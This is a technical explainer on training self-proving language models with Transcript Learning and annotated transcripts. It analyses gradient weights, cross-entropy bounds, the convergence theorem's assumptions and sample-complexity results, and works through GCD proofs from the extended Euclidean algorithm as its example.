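The weight causes serious trouble at the start of training. In the GCD task, the model chooses each of nine tokens from a vocabulary of about 210. If it gives every token the same probability, the weight is 210⁻⁹, or about 10⁻²¹. The table shows how the weight of a nine-token proof grows with the probability of each token. These figures, too, are arithmetic, not results from the paper.

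| Probability of each token | Weight of the transcript |
|---|---|
| 1/210 | about 10⁻²¹ |
| 0.1 | 10⁻⁹ |
| 0.5 | 0.002 |
| 0.9 | 0.39 |
| 0.99 | 0.91 |

The longer training runs of Amit and colleagues processed about 100 million samples. If every sample had a weight of 10⁻²¹, together they would move the parameters about 10⁻¹³ times as far as a single sample does in cross-entropy training at the same learning rate. The weight shrinks further as proofs get longer. With 20 tokens, it would be about 10⁻⁴⁶, which 32-bit floating-point arithmetic rounds to zero.

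The lemma is still correct. A(θ) is almost flat near a uniform model, because the chance of reproducing a whole transcript stays negligible after a small change to the parameters. Gradient ascent therefore makes no visible progress there.

AdamW, the optimiser Amit and colleagues used, does not solve this problem. It divides each parameter's step by a running measure of how large its recent gradients were, which should cancel any factor common to all gradients. But it also adds a small constant to the divisor, normally 10⁻⁸, to avoid dividing by zero. When gradients are around 10⁻²¹, that constant dominates and the steps stay tiny. AdamW also shrinks the parameters slightly at every iteration (weight decay), which would pull them towards zero much faster than the gradients could move them anywhere useful. A smaller constant would restore the length of the steps, but the transcripts with the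 largest weights would still dominate each batch.

In practice, the learner can avoid this problem by starting with cross-entropy. Once the model gives most of the recorded tokens a high probability, the weights are no longer tiny, and the learner can switch to the update of Algorithm 1 to maximise the agreement itself.

### Why cross-entropy also works

Cross-entropy training does not follow the gradient of A(θ), so the gradient lemma does not justify it. Amit and colleagues define the loss that corresponds to Transcript Learning as 1 − p, the probability that the model fails to reproduce the transcript. They add that other losses may also lead to self-proving models. A short argument outside the paper gives a guarantee for cross-entropy.

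The argument uses Jensen's inequality. Because the logarithm is concave, the average of the logarithms of several numbers is at most the logarithm of their average. Applied to the probability p of reproducing a random accepted transcript, this gives

E[ log p ] ≤ log E[ p ] = log A(θ).

The left side is minus the expected cross-entropy, E[L]. Combining this with the bound on Verifiability gives

ver(θ) ≥ A(θ) ≥ e^(−E[L]).

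Lowering the cross-entropy therefore raises a lower bound on Verifiability, and this bound has a useful gradient even where A(θ) is nearly flat. If the loss on fresh transcripts averages 0.01 per token (in natural logarithms), a nine-token proof has an expected loss of 0.09, so Verifiability is at least 91%. If the loss averages 0.1 per token, the guarantee drops to about 41%. Software often reports the average per token, so one has to multiply by the number of prover tokens before using the bound. If transcripts differ in length, one should sum the loss within each transcript, then average over transcripts.

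A loss measured on a finite sample only estimates E[L], and the estimate can be too low if the sample misses rare transcripts to which the model assigns very low probability. The transcripts must also meet the same conditions on inputs and questions that apply to the agreement.

How tight the bound is depends on how evenly the model's ability is spread. Compare two models on ten equally likely inputs, each with one recorded proof:

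- The specialist reproduces nine of the proofs with certainty and the tenth with probability 10⁻²⁰. Its agreement is 0.9, but its average loss is about 4.6, which guarantees only 1%.
- The generalist reproduces each proof with probability 0.5. Its agreement is 0.5 and its average loss is about 0.69, which guarantees 50%.

Cross-entropy training favors the generalist, while Algorithm 1 favors the specialist. The specialist is better for a user who wants accepted proofs on the first attempt for as many inputs as possible. The generalist's advantage is that a few retries will usually produce an accepted proof for any input.

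The two objectives do not conflict if the generator always gives the same proof for the same input and some setting of the parameters reproduces all of these proofs. Both objectives then have the same best solution, with an agreement of 1 and a loss of zero.

### Which update produced the published results?

The paper does not make clear which update its experiments used. Its appendix states that the learner ignored the input and the padding "when computing the loss", but does not name the loss. An earlier version describes the method as accumulating gradients from the cross-entropy loss at each token, which fits the sum in step 4 but does not mention the product. The paper's saved models, available in *Self-Proving GPT Models for GCD* (2024), come from runs of 100,000 iterations, but their parameters do not record the formula that produced them.

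Circumstantial evidence suggests that the training loss was cross-entropy. Amit and colleagues trained their models from scratch with nanoGPT, Andrej Karpathy's small public implementation of GPT, which uses cross-entropy by default. They used batches of 1,024 samples and a learning rate of 0.0007. After 100,000 iterations on transcripts without intermediate steps, a model reached a Verifiability of 60.3%. If the learner had multiplied each gradient by the probability of the whole transcript, a model that began with nearly uniform predictions should hardly have changed.

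The experiments are therefore good evidence that imitating accepted transcripts can produce a self-proving model, but weaker evidence about Algorithm 1 as written. The convergence theorem for Algorithm 1 does not automatically apply to a run with cross-entropy and AdamW.

### Right answers with invalid proofs

The typical failure after Transcript Learning is a correct answer followed by a proof that V rejects. For example, the GCD of 46 and 39 is 1, and the extended Euclidean algorithm gives the coefficients −11 and 13, since −11 · 46 + 13 · 39 = 1. If the model writes 12 instead of 13, the answer is still right and eight of its nine tokens match the transcript, but V rejects because the sum is −38 instead of 1.

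Imitation does little to prevent such near misses. Cross-entropy depends only on the probability of the recorded token, so it counts 12 and 200 as equally wrong substitutes for 13. V also gives no credit for being close, and it checks the proof as a whole, so one wrong digit causes rejection even when eight other tokens are correct. Coefficients are also harder to guess than the answer, because the GCD is often a small number, while the coefficients depend on every quotient that the Euclidean algorithm computes.

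In the GCD experiment without intermediate steps, the model reached 98.8% correctness but only 60.3% Verifiability. Since V accepts no wrong answers, the difference consists of correct answers with invalid proofs, which make up 38.5% of inputs. This failure accounts for about 97% of V's rejections.

V's accept-or-reject bit does not reveal this, but V is a program, and the learner can make it log the result of each check. During testing, the log should also record whether the answer was correct and the value of z₀x₀ + z₁x₁. For the GCD verifier, the entries fall into five patterns:

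| Log entry | Meaning |
|---|---|
| V cannot read the numbers, or y is not positive | The output is malformed |
| y fails to divide x₀ or x₁ | The answer is wrong |
| y divides both, the equation fails, and y is the GCD | The answer is right and the proof is invalid |
| y divides both, the equation fails, and y is not the GCD | The answer is a smaller common divisor |
| All checks pass | The answer is right and the proof is valid |

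Only the two patterns in which y divides both inputs and the equation fails require the true GCD to tell them apart.

Each pattern needs a different fix. Malformed output is normal early in training, but if it persists, the mask may be excluding the delimiters or signs from the loss. Wrong answers suggest that the model hasn't learned the task itself, perhaps because of too little training or too few examples of some kind of input. If the answers are correct and the divisibility checks pass but the equation fails, the problem is the coefficients. Adding intermediate steps of the Euclidean algorithm to the transcripts addresses this directly, whereas longer training on the same transcripts may be inefficient.

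The learner should also log whether each accepted proof is identical to the generator's. The share of all attempts that match exactly estimates the agreement, and the other accepted attempts contain valid proofs that differ from the generator's. If there are many of these, the training loss makes the model look worse than it is, and V's decisions are a better guide to when to stop training.

For a verifier with several rounds, the log should record the first failed check and its round. A model that usually fails in the first round has not learned the basic form of a reply. If failures are spread evenly over ten rounds, the model's individual replies may be good but not reliable enough to pass all ten, since a 95% success rate per round gives only about a 60% chance of doing so.

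## How many transcripts suffice, and under what assumptions

Transcript Learning follows the gradient of the agreement A(θ), which is a lower bound on Verifiability. Even with correct gradients, the learner may need too many steps or get stuck where the agreement is low. Amit and colleagues prove one convergence theorem, which gives a sufficient number of transcripts under four assumptions.

### The theorem

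Fix a verifier V, an input distribution μ, an honest transcript generator and a tolerated failure rate ε. The length of a list of parameters, or norm, is the square root of the sum of their squares. The assumptions are:

- *Concavity.* A(θ) is a concave function of θ, so a straight line between two points of its graph never rises above the graph.
- *Bounded gradients.* For all parameters, texts and next tokens, the gradient of the token's log-probability has norm at most B_Lip.
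- *A good model exists.* Some parameters θ\* with norm below B_Norm have A(θ\*) ≥ 1 − ε/2.
- *Bounded proofs.* The prover sends at most C tokens, including the answer.

Suppose Algorithm 1 runs on

N ≥ 4C² · B_Norm² · B_Lip² / ε²

transcripts with learning rate λ = B_Norm / (C · B_Lip · √N). Then the expected Verifiability of its output is at least 1 − ε.

The expectation is over the transcripts that the learner draws, so a single run can do worse. But the failure rate is never negative and averages at most ε, so it reaches 2ε in at most half of all runs. If the learner trains ten models on separate transcripts, at least one has a failure rate below 2ε with probability above 99.9%. Running V on fresh inputs helps identify such a model.

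### Why the theorem holds

The proof treats Algorithm 1 as stochastic gradient ascent, a method for maximizing a function using gradient estimates that are noisy but correct on average. The gradient lemma provides these estimates. The proof also uses a limit on the size of each step and a textbook convergence result with a short derivation.

The update direction is v = (∏ α_s) · (Σ d_s). The product is at most 1, and the sum has at most C terms, each with norm at most B_Lip. So ‖v‖ ≤ G, where G = C · B_Lip.

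Now consider the squared distance from the current parameters θᵢ to the good parameters θ\*. After one step it is

‖θᵢ₊₁ − θ\*‖² = ‖θᵢ − θ\*‖² − 2λ vᵢ · (θ\* − θᵢ) + λ²‖vᵢ‖².

On average, vᵢ equals the gradient of A at θᵢ. A concave function lies below its tangents, so

∇A(θᵢ) · (θ\* − θᵢ) ≥ A(θ\*) − A(θᵢ).

Each step therefore reduces the squared distance, on average, by at least 2λ times the remaining gap in agreement, minus an error of at most λ²G². The squared distance starts below B_Norm², because Algorithm 1 starts at zero, and it can't become negative. Summing over N steps gives

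average gap ≤ B_Norm² / (2λN) + λG² / 2.

As the learning rate increases, the first term shrinks and the second grows. The learning rate in the theorem makes the two terms equal, so their sum is B_Norm · G / √N. For the stated N, this sum is at most ε/2.

Because agreement is concave, the averaged parameters have at least the average agreement of all the iterations. Their expected agreement is therefore at least A(θ\*) − ε/2, which is at least 1 − ε. Verifiability is at least as high as agreement, so expected Verifiability is also at least 1 − ε.

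### A numerical example

With C = 10, B_Norm = 10, B_Lip = 1 and ε = 0.1, the theorem asks for

4 · 10² · 10² · 1² / 0.1² = 4,000,000

transcripts and a learning rate of 0.0005. If the proof has 5 tokens instead of 10, one million transcripts are enough. Halving ε has the opposite effect, so a Verifiability of 95% takes 16 million transcripts and 99% takes 400 million. Amit and colleagues conclude from the C² that proof systems with little communication make training more efficient.

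These inputs are invented, and the paper does not estimate B_Norm or B_Lip for its own models. The theorem also assumes a fresh transcript at every step, but the paper's longer runs reused data, drawing about 100 million samples from a dataset of roughly 10 million sequences.

### Concavity on a bounded region

The tests of the assumptions that follow, and the calculations in them, are not in the paper.

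Read literally, the concavity assumption makes A(θ) concave on the whole parameter space, which forces it to be constant. If A had a nonzero slope at some point, it would lie on or below a sloping tangent that eventually drops below zero, but A is a probability and can't be negative. If A is constant, every model in the family, including the untrained one, has an agreement of at least 1 − ε/2, so there is nothing to learn.

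A is presumably meant to be concave on the ball of parameters with norm at most B_Norm. Amit and colleagues describe this ball as the set over which the optimisation runs, but Algorithm 1 does not keep the parameters inside it. A step can have length B_Norm / √N, so N steps could move the parameters as far as B_Norm · √N from zero. In the numerical example, that distance is 20,000, while the ball has radius 10.

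Projecting θ onto the ball of radius B_Norm after each update repairs the argument. If the norm of θ exceeds B_Norm, the learner multiplies θ by B_Norm / ‖θ‖, which moves it to the nearest point of the ball. With B_Norm = 10, for example, the point (9, 12) has norm 15 and moves to (6, 8). Projection never increases the distance to a point inside the ball, and θ\* is inside, so the squared-distance argument still works with the same N. This fix requires the Euclidean norm, although the formal theorem allows any norm.

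The ball also makes the bounded-gradient assumption more plausible. In a network with several layers, the gradient for one layer's weights can grow with the weights of later layers, so there may be no finite B_Lip that bounds the gradient over the whole parameter space.

### What concavity requires of the untrained model

Even on the ball, concavity is a demanding assumption. The tangent at θ = 0 gives

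A(θ\*) ≤ A(0) + B_Norm · ‖∇A(0)‖.

The gradient lemma multiplies each transcript's gradient by the probability of reproducing that transcript, so ‖∇A(0)‖ ≤ C · B_Lip · A(0). Combining the two inequalities gives

A(0) ≥ A(θ\*) / (1 + C · B_Norm · B_Lip).

With the numbers from the example, the untrained model must reproduce at least 0.95/101 of the transcripts, or about 0.9%. A uniform model on the nine-token GCD proof reproduces about one in 10²¹. For that model, the theorem can apply only if C · B_Norm · B_Lip is at least about 7 · 10²⁰, and it then requires more than 10⁴⁴ transcripts at ε = 0.1. The theorem is therefore consistent with the vanishing weight at the start of training, but doesn't show how to avoid it.

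Suppose a proof has n tokens and each token's probability α depends on its own parameter u through α = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ), as in the earlier two-token example. The probability of the whole proof is then concave in these parameters wherever every α is at least n/(n + 1). For nine tokens the threshold is 0.9, and a model with every α at 0.9 already writes the whole proof with probability 0.39.

In this simple model, the theorem describes the final phase of training, so it suits a learner who trains first with cross-entropy and then switches to Algorithm 1. The proof also works from any starting point θ₀ if we replace B_Norm with the distance from θ₀ to θ\* and assume concavity on a ball of that radius around θ₀.

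### Neural networks are not concave

Neural networks generally violate the concavity assumption. Reordering the units in one layer doesn't change what a network computes, so all reorderings of the best network are equally good. If concavity held, averaging their parameters would give a network at least as good as the best one. But averaging makes all units in that layer identical, so the layer becomes equivalent to a single unit. Projection does not avoid this problem, because the average also lies inside the ball.

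Amit and colleagues concede that convexity (the equivalent condition for a loss) fails for deep networks in general. They defend the assumption on the grounds that convex settings provide clean tools for first results, that such assumptions are common in machine learning theory, and that other researchers have proved convergence without convexity in some settings. This is a fair defence of the theorem as a study of an ideal case, but it does not make N a prediction for a transformer. A proof without convexity would need other assumptions, which someone would have to check for Transcript Learning.

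They defend the assumption that θ\* exists on different grounds, calling it necessary because no training method can find a self-proving model in a family that contains none. They also cite work showing that transformers can in principle carry out any computation, but this does not settle whether a model of fixed size can find two Bézout coefficients while writing only nine tokens.

### When the generator has several valid proofs

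The paper's informal version of the theorem requires θ\* to have high Verifiability, while the formal version and its proof require high agreement. The two requirements differ greatly when an input has several valid proofs.

As in the earlier example of a generator with two proofs, the agreement can't exceed the probability of the generator's most likely proof. If the generator is equally likely to output each of k valid proofs for every input, the agreement is at most 1/k, even though Verifiability may be 1. With k = 2, the condition A(θ\*) ≥ 1 − ε/2 forces ε to be at least 1, so the theorem's lower bound on Verifiability is no higher than zero. The bound can be higher when one proof is more likely than the others. If the generator outputs its most likely proof with probability q on every input, the bound is at most 2q − 1, or 80% when q = 0.9.

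The inputs 212 and 159 have many more valid proofs than the two given earlier, (1, −1) and (4, −5), because adding 3 to the first coefficient and subtracting 4 from the second always produces another valid pair. With two base-210 digits per coefficient, 22,050 valid pairs fit. If a generator chose evenly among them, agreement on this input could be at most about 0.005%.

Training on mixed proofs can also lead the model to write invalid ones. A model trained on both pairs has to take both coefficients from the same pair. If it writes 1 and then −5, the sum is −583 and V rejects, although each coefficient appears in a valid proof.

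The practical rule is to fix one canonical proof for each input. The extended Euclidean algorithm does this automatically because it always returns the same coefficients for the same pair. Zhao and Kang build the rule into their theorem statement by defining agreement against a single transcript per input. For interactive verifiers, the rule means that the prover has one fixed reply to each question, given the conversation so far. Such a prover always exists in principle because, as Amit and colleagues note, fixing an honest prover's random choices makes it deterministic.

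When a stored file contains mixed proofs, the learner can sometimes convert them to a canonical form. For a GCD proof, replace z₀ by its remainder after division by x₁/y, then solve the equation for z₁. If the proof is (4, −5) and x₁/y is 3, the remainder is 1 and the converted proof is (1, −1). If no such conversion exists, it helps to use transcripts from a single source that writes proofs consistently. A short proof that the model can compute easily is the natural choice for the canonical form.

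### Does a proof twice as long need four times as many transcripts?

The C² is an upper bound from a loose estimate in the proof, which takes the product ∏ α_s to be 1 and every gradient d_s to have its maximum norm. These can't both happen, because a token that the model predicts with near certainty has a gradient near zero.

The probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to 1, so their gradients add up to zero. It follows that ‖d_s‖ ≤ 2B_Lip · (1 − α_s). Let p be the product ∏ α_s. Since 1 − α is never more than ln(1/α), the sum of the terms 1 − α_s is at most ln(1/p). The update direction therefore satisfies

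‖v‖ ≤ 2B_Lip · p · ln(1/p) ≤ 2B_Lip / e,

because p · ln(1/p) is never more than 1/e. The number of tokens no longer appears. Using this limit as G in the proof, with the learning rate set to match, gives

N ≥ (16/e²) · B_Norm² · B_Lip² / ε².

For the numerical example, this is about 21,700 transcripts instead of 4 million, under the same assumptions. Proof length can still matter, because longer proofs may require a larger B_Norm or B_Lip. Longer proofs also make the concavity assumption harder to satisfy, because the untrained model's chance of reproducing the whole proof falls with each extra token.

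Research on imitation learning, in which a learner copies the recorded decisions of an expert, has reached a similar conclusion about length by another route. Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, analyse a learner that chooses from a finite set Π of policies the one with the lowest cross-entropy on n recordings. For a deterministic expert, with probability at least 1 − δ, the squared Hellinger distance between the learned and the expert behaviour is at most

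2 · ln(|Π|/δ) / n.

The Hellinger distance measures how much two probability distributions differ. The horizon, which is the number of decisions in a recording, does not appear in this bound. In Transcript Learning, it is the number of tokens the prover sends.

Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, prove a version that also covers an expert who picks at random among several correct answers. For a verifier that asks no questions, one can take V's acceptance as the measure of correctness. If Π contains the transcript generator, then with probability at least 1 − δ the learned model satisfies

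ver(θ) ≥ 1 − 6 · ln(2|Π|/δ) / m,

where m is the number of transcripts.

This bound has several advantages over the convergence theorem of Amit and colleagues. It covers cross-entropy, which the GCD experiments probably used, and it doesn't require concavity. The number of transcripts grows as 1/ε instead of 1/ε². The bound also holds when an input has several valid proofs, provided that some model in Π reproduces the generator's mixture of proofs. But it assumes that the learner finds the best-fitting model in Π, and gradient descent on a neural network may not. The convergence theorem does cover the optimisation, but only by assuming concavity, which makes the optimisation easy.

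The bound is also far too large to use for planning. For a model with 6.3 million 32-bit parameters, ln|Π| is about 1.4 · 10⁸. To guarantee 60% Verifiability, the formula requires about 2.1 billion transcripts, though there are only 100 million ordered pairs of integers up to 10,000. The GCD model reached 60.3% with a dataset of about 10 million transcripts.

Length can also enter through |Π|. If each token position had its own parameters, ln|Π| would grow in proportion to the number of tokens. A transformer avoids this by sharing most of its parameters across positions. *Exponential Sample Complexity Separation between Flat and Hierarchical Agentic Theorem Provers* (2026) studies imitation of successful proofs under a deterministic verifier, where one of the quantities that matter is the average length or complexity of the teacher's proofs. An average is less sensitive to a few very long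 proofs than the maximum C.

### When the learner does not know which answers are correct

More recently, Joshi and colleagues studied how many demonstrations a learner needs if it does not know the rule for correctness. They assume only that the rule belongs to a known finite class R, and show that maximising likelihood, or equivalently minimising cross-entropy, can then fail.

In the simplest example, one rule accepts only the answer 0, and the other accepts both 0 and 1. If the first rule is correct, every demonstration shows 0. Both rules fit this data, so a learner that may choose any policy allowed by either rule can match every demonstration and still wrongly answer 1 on new inputs.

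Their alternative gives each candidate rule a weight, initially 1, and handles each input as follows:

1. Give the answer whose accepting rules have the largest total weight.
2. Look at the demonstrated answer, and set the weight of every rule that rejects it to zero.
3. Double the weight of each remaining rule that rejects the learner's own answer.

The total weight never increases, because the doubled rules weigh no more than the eliminated ones. Each mistake doubles the weight of the true rule, so the learner makes at most log₂|R| mistakes. A standard conversion turns this bound into a sample size of order ln|R|/ε, regardless of how many answers are correct. If the demonstrator is sometimes wrong, part of the error shrinks more slowly, and in the worst case the number of samples needed is proportional to 1/ε². *The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations*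 (2026) recovers the 1/ε rate for imperfect demonstrators when the learner may give at least two answers and only one has to be good.

*PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (Hanneke, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) studies classes that may be infinite, where each input has at most ℓ correct answers. If such a class is learnable and has finitely many possible answers, on the order of (1/ε)^ℓ demonstrations suffice, up to logarithmic factors, and some classes need that many. The same classes need only about 1/ε examples if the learner sees all correct answers or can ask a checker whether its own answer is correct. For ℓ = 3 and ε = 0.01, the two counts are a million and a hundred, ignoring constants.

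One example shows why a checker can help so much. In every possible rule but one, answer 1 is correct for all inputs, along with either 2 or 3 depending on the input. In the remaining rule, exactly 2 and 3 are correct. Asking the checker once about answer 1 is enough to tell which case holds. Demonstrations that never show answer 1 give no information about whether it is correct, and no number of them is enough to learn the class.

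These results do not transfer directly to self-proving models, because there the learner has V's code. R has only one member, so ln|R| is zero and the learner needs no demonstrations to learn which proofs are valid. In principle, it could try every proof until V accepts one. For 212 and 159, there are about 7.8 billion pairs of coefficients with up to two digits each, and a random pair is valid about once in 350,000 tries. The learner can avoid this search by using transcripts, so a useful bound would have to account for computation as well as the number of examples.

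Sample bounds for checkers also obscure how much searching the learner must do. The checker-based rate of Hanneke and colleagues has an extra factor equal to the number of possible answers, because their learner guesses at random. For strings of nine tokens from a vocabulary of 210, that factor is about 10²¹. The results of Hanneke and colleagues and of Joshi and colleagues are more relevant to training on human-written solutions when no program can check new ones.

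### Bounds that are still missing

There seems to be no newer sample bound specifically for self-proving models. Amit and colleagues leave better bounds for Transcript Learning and a convergence theorem for Reinforcement Learning from Verifier Feedback to future work. In his March 2026 slides, Paradise repeats the original paper's theorem and lists sample bounds for the reinforcement learning method as work still to be done, jointly with Nicolas Flammarion.

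Paradise also asks whether a combinatorial dimension of the problem or its proof system determines how many samples a learner needs, as the VC dimension does for yes-or-no classification. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that a class of rules can label in every possible way. A class is learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite, and the number of examples needed grows roughly in proportion to it.

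Hanneke and colleagues have found dimensions of this kind for learning from demonstrations. Their dimensions depend on the answers that several possible rules share. If a demonstrator shows only shared answers, the learner can't tell the rules apart and has to find an answer that satisfies all of them. They also prove that if the number of correct answers per input has no fixed limit, no dimension determined by finite subclasses can characterise learnability. The GCD verifier accepts infinitely many proofs for every input, so a similar theory for self-proving models would have to limit proof length, fix canonical proofs or use the learner's knowledge of V.

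Related work on provers and verifiers addresses narrower questions. *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (2026) bounds the error on new theorems of a prover trained on theorems with known proofs. The bound uses Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well a class of functions can fit random noise, and assumes that the class contains a prover that is always right. *Verify to Amplify* (2026) studies learned verifiers for chains of reasoning and shows that learning only from a perfect verifier's transcripts can take more examples than interactive learning, by a factor proportional to the VC dimension of the verifier class. This factor does not apply to self-proving models because their verifier is fixed.

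## Adding intermediate reasoning to the transcripts

Designers of proof systems try to keep messages short. Paradise lists short messages among the efficiency goals of an interactive proof, along with a fast verifier and few rounds, so the honest prover sends only what V needs for its checks. But a short proof can be hard to produce without writing out the intermediate steps. To prove that GCD(92, 78) = 2, the honest prover runs the extended Euclidean algorithm, discards the intermediate results and sends the coefficients −11 and 13. A model that imitates this transcript has to write −11 straight after the answer.

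Annotated Transcript Learning (ATL) adds the intermediate steps behind each proof to the training transcripts. The model learns to write these steps before its proof, and a small program removes them before anything reaches the verifier V.

### The annotator and the extractor

Amit and colleagues add two programs to Transcript Learning. The annotator takes an input x and an accepted transcript π and returns a longer transcript π̃, with intermediate steps of the computation before each reply. The extractor takes a reply with its steps and returns the reply alone, which it can do by simply deleting a fixed number of tokens.

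The learner runs the annotator on every transcript and then trains on π̃ as it would on π. The steps count as the prover's tokens, so the mask keeps them in the loss. If V sends several questions, the model's text keeps all its earlier steps, but V receives only the extracted replies.

None of this affects soundness. V runs the same program on the same kind of message as before, and its guarantee covers every prover, including a model with an extractor attached. Even a bug in the extractor can't raise the chance of accepting a wrong answer above s, though it can spoil valid proofs. (The user does have to rely on the answer y that V checked, not on some other number in the steps.)

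The agreement remains a lower bound on Verifiability, because if the model reproduces all of π̃, the extractor returns the replies in π, which V accepts. The bound can be looser than before, since a model can make a mistake in an intermediate step and still write a valid proof.

With an interactive verifier, the annotator should write the steps before each reply using only the information available to the prover at that point. The annotator receives the complete transcript, so it could otherwise write steps before the reply a₁ that depend on the later question q₂. In a real interaction, the model could only guess such steps.

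### The steps for 92 and 78

Amit and colleagues trace the extended Euclidean algorithm on 46 and 39. Doubling both inputs doubles every remainder but leaves the quotients and coefficients unchanged, so the trace for 92 and 78 has the same number of steps.

The algorithm keeps three numbers per step. The number r starts with the two inputs and then runs through the remainders, s is the coefficient of 92 in r, and q is the next quotient. After the first two rows, the rules are

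r_{t+2} = r_t − q_t · r_{t+1}

s_{t+2} = s_t − q_t · s_{t+1}

where q_t is r_t / r_{t+1} rounded down.

| Step | s | r | q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 92 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 78 | 5 |
| 3 | 1 | 14 | 1 |
| 4 | −5 | 8 | 1 |
| 5 | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| End | −11 | 2 | |

The last row gives the answer, 2, and the first coefficient, −11. The second coefficient follows from the equation that V checks: (2 + 11 · 92) / 78 = 1014 / 78 = 13.

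The annotator includes only the first T steps to keep the text short. With T = 3 and numbers in base 210, the whole sequence is as follows, where each letter stands for the delimiter that ends a number.

| Part | Tokens |
|---|---|
| Input | +, 92, x₀, +, 78, x₁ |
| Answer | +, 2, y |
| Step 1 | +, 1, s′, +, 92, r′, +, 1, q′ |
| Step 2 | +, 0, s″, +, 78, r″, +, 5, q″ |
| Step 3 | +, 1, s‴, +, 14, r‴, +, 1, q‴ |
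| Proof | −, 11, z₀, +, 13, z₁ |

The model now writes 36 tokens instead of nine, and the extractor keeps only the six in the last row as the proof. V receives this proof and the answer.

After the third step, the model still has to compute −11 using values that don't appear in the text: the remainders 8 and 6, the quotient 1, and the values −5 and 6 for s. It also has to choose the sign before the digits, because the minus sign comes first. Once −11 is in the text, the model can compute 13 with a multiplication, an addition and a division.

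When a pair needs fewer than T steps, the annotator fills the remaining places by repeating the last step, which contains the final coefficients. All sequences then have the same layout, so the learner can test the model on many inputs at once. Amit and colleagues report that this made testing about 1,000 times faster.

The answer comes before the steps, so the steps can help the model with the proof but not with computing the GCD. This fits what Amit and colleagues found when they trained models on GCDs, where annotation left correctness almost unchanged. Soundness doesn't require this order. An annotator could put the steps before the answer, as language models usually do when they reason in text, as long as the model fixes its answer before V sends its first query.

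### Why written steps make the proof easier

A transformer computes each token with a fixed number of layers, eight in the GCD models, while the Euclidean algorithm can take from one to nearly 20 divisions on inputs up to 10,000. Without annotation, the network has to fit the whole computation of the first coefficient into very few forward passes. Annotation adds intermediate results to the text, so later passes can use them as inputs.

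Each new token is then easier to compute from the tokens before it. For example, the 14 in step 3 is 92 − 1 · 78, and all three of those numbers are already in the text. Some tokens need no arithmetic. In step 1, s is always 1 and r is the first input. In step 2, s is always 0 and r is the second input. In step 3, s is always 1 unless the algorithm finishes sooner. Only the three quotients and the remainder 14, four of the nine added numbers, have to be calculated.

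Reordering the annotations could make some tokens even easier to produce. To write the quotient 5 in step 2, the model has to divide 78 by 14, but 14 doesn't appear until step 3. If the annotator wrote each remainder before the quotient that uses it, the model would need only one operation per number.

Amit and colleagues cite Lee and colleagues (2023) for the finding that training on more intermediate steps improves performance in arithmetic. Amit and colleagues' own models also improved as T increased. These models proved answers for more inputs than T steps of the Euclidean algorithm could solve, so they learned something about the steps that the transcripts left out.

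### How many examples the steps save

*A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (Joshi, Vardi and colleagues, 2025) analyses a learner that must find a rule f for choosing the next token. Starting from a prompt, f generates a token, appends it to the text and repeats this L times. The last token is the answer. During training, the learner sees either the whole chain of L tokens or only the prompt and the answer.

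Suppose the vocabulary has two tokens and f comes from a class with VC dimension d. Leaving out the dependence on accuracy, the number of examples that suffice is of order

- d · log L with the steps
- d · L without them.

The difference comes from the number of texts on which f's behaviour matters. With m complete chains of L tokens, f has to predict the next token after mL known texts. Without the steps, different candidates for f may produce different chains, so up to about m · 2ᴸ texts can matter. For 1,000 chains of 36 tokens, the counts are 36,000 and about 7 · 10¹³. The number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of these counts, so 2ᴸ becomes a factor of L, which is unavoidable for some classes.

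As in imitation learning, the result with steps depends on using the same f at every position.

Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (2026) later removed the logarithm in *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning*. They prove that with the steps, the number of examples needn't grow with L if the VC dimension is finite. Without the steps, the number can grow at almost any rate between constant and linear, depending on the class. They also show that no single dimension of the class can characterise when the growth is slower than linear and bound its rate.

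The bound of Hanneke and colleagues has an extra factor that can be exponential in d. *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging* (Altabaa, Lafferty and Montasser, 2026) removes this factor with a simple method. The learner draws several random samples from its transcripts, trains a model on each, and chooses each token by majority vote among the models. For L = 36 and a failure probability of 5%, the method uses 11 models. Only a majority of the models has to be right at each step, and different models can fail at different steps. A single model would have to be right at every step, which introduces an extra factor of log L for some classes and training rules.

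This result applies to self-proving models quite directly. Altabaa and colleagues count an output as wrong if any token in the chain differs from the demonstration. For a model without randomness, the share of outputs that are right in this sense is the agreement on annotated transcripts. If V asks no questions and some model in the class reproduces every annotated transcript, then with probability at least 1 − δ the Verifiability after n transcripts is at least

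1 − c · (d + log(1/δ)) / n

for some constant c. With more than two tokens, a related quantity called the graph dimension replaces d.

### The steps also save computation

Annotation probably doesn't help in practice by reducing the number of examples needed. Joshi and colleagues show that a finite class of rules can be learned from a number of examples proportional to the logarithm of the class's size, whether or not the examples include intermediate steps. Any network that stores its parameters with fixed precision belongs to a finite class, so this bound is the same for it with or without annotation.

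The clearer advantage of including the steps is shorter computing time, because the learner can treat every position as a separate next-token problem with a given input and correct output. If the transcripts omit the steps, the learner has to find a rule that reaches the right answer after L steps without being shown any of them.

Joshi and colleagues make this precise for linear thresholds, which compute a weighted sum of the last d bits and write 1 if the sum is large enough. Linear programming finds a suitable rule in polynomial time from complete chains. But no polynomial-time algorithm can learn these rules from the answers alone, assuming that certain shallow circuits are hard to learn. That assumption holds if, for example, nobody can efficiently invert RSA encryption.

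They also construct a class of rules that can run any short program for a long time. The number of examples needed depends mainly on the program's length, and when the examples include the intermediate steps, training takes time polynomial in the program's running time. The extended Euclidean algorithm is such a program, since a few lines of code handle inputs of any size.

Two differences limit what these theorems imply for ATL. In the theory, a learner that isn't given the steps still produces a model that writes L tokens, but a model trained on bare GCD proofs writes no intermediate tokens. The theory also assumes that the learner is given the complete chain. A cutoff of T = 3 omits the rest of the chain, so getting from the last included step to the coefficients may remain as hard to learn as a bare proof.

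### What annotation costs

When every number fits in one digit, each step adds nine tokens, so a model with cutoff T writes 1 + T times as many tokens as before. Running the model takes more compute by at least about the same factor, while V needs no more compute than before.

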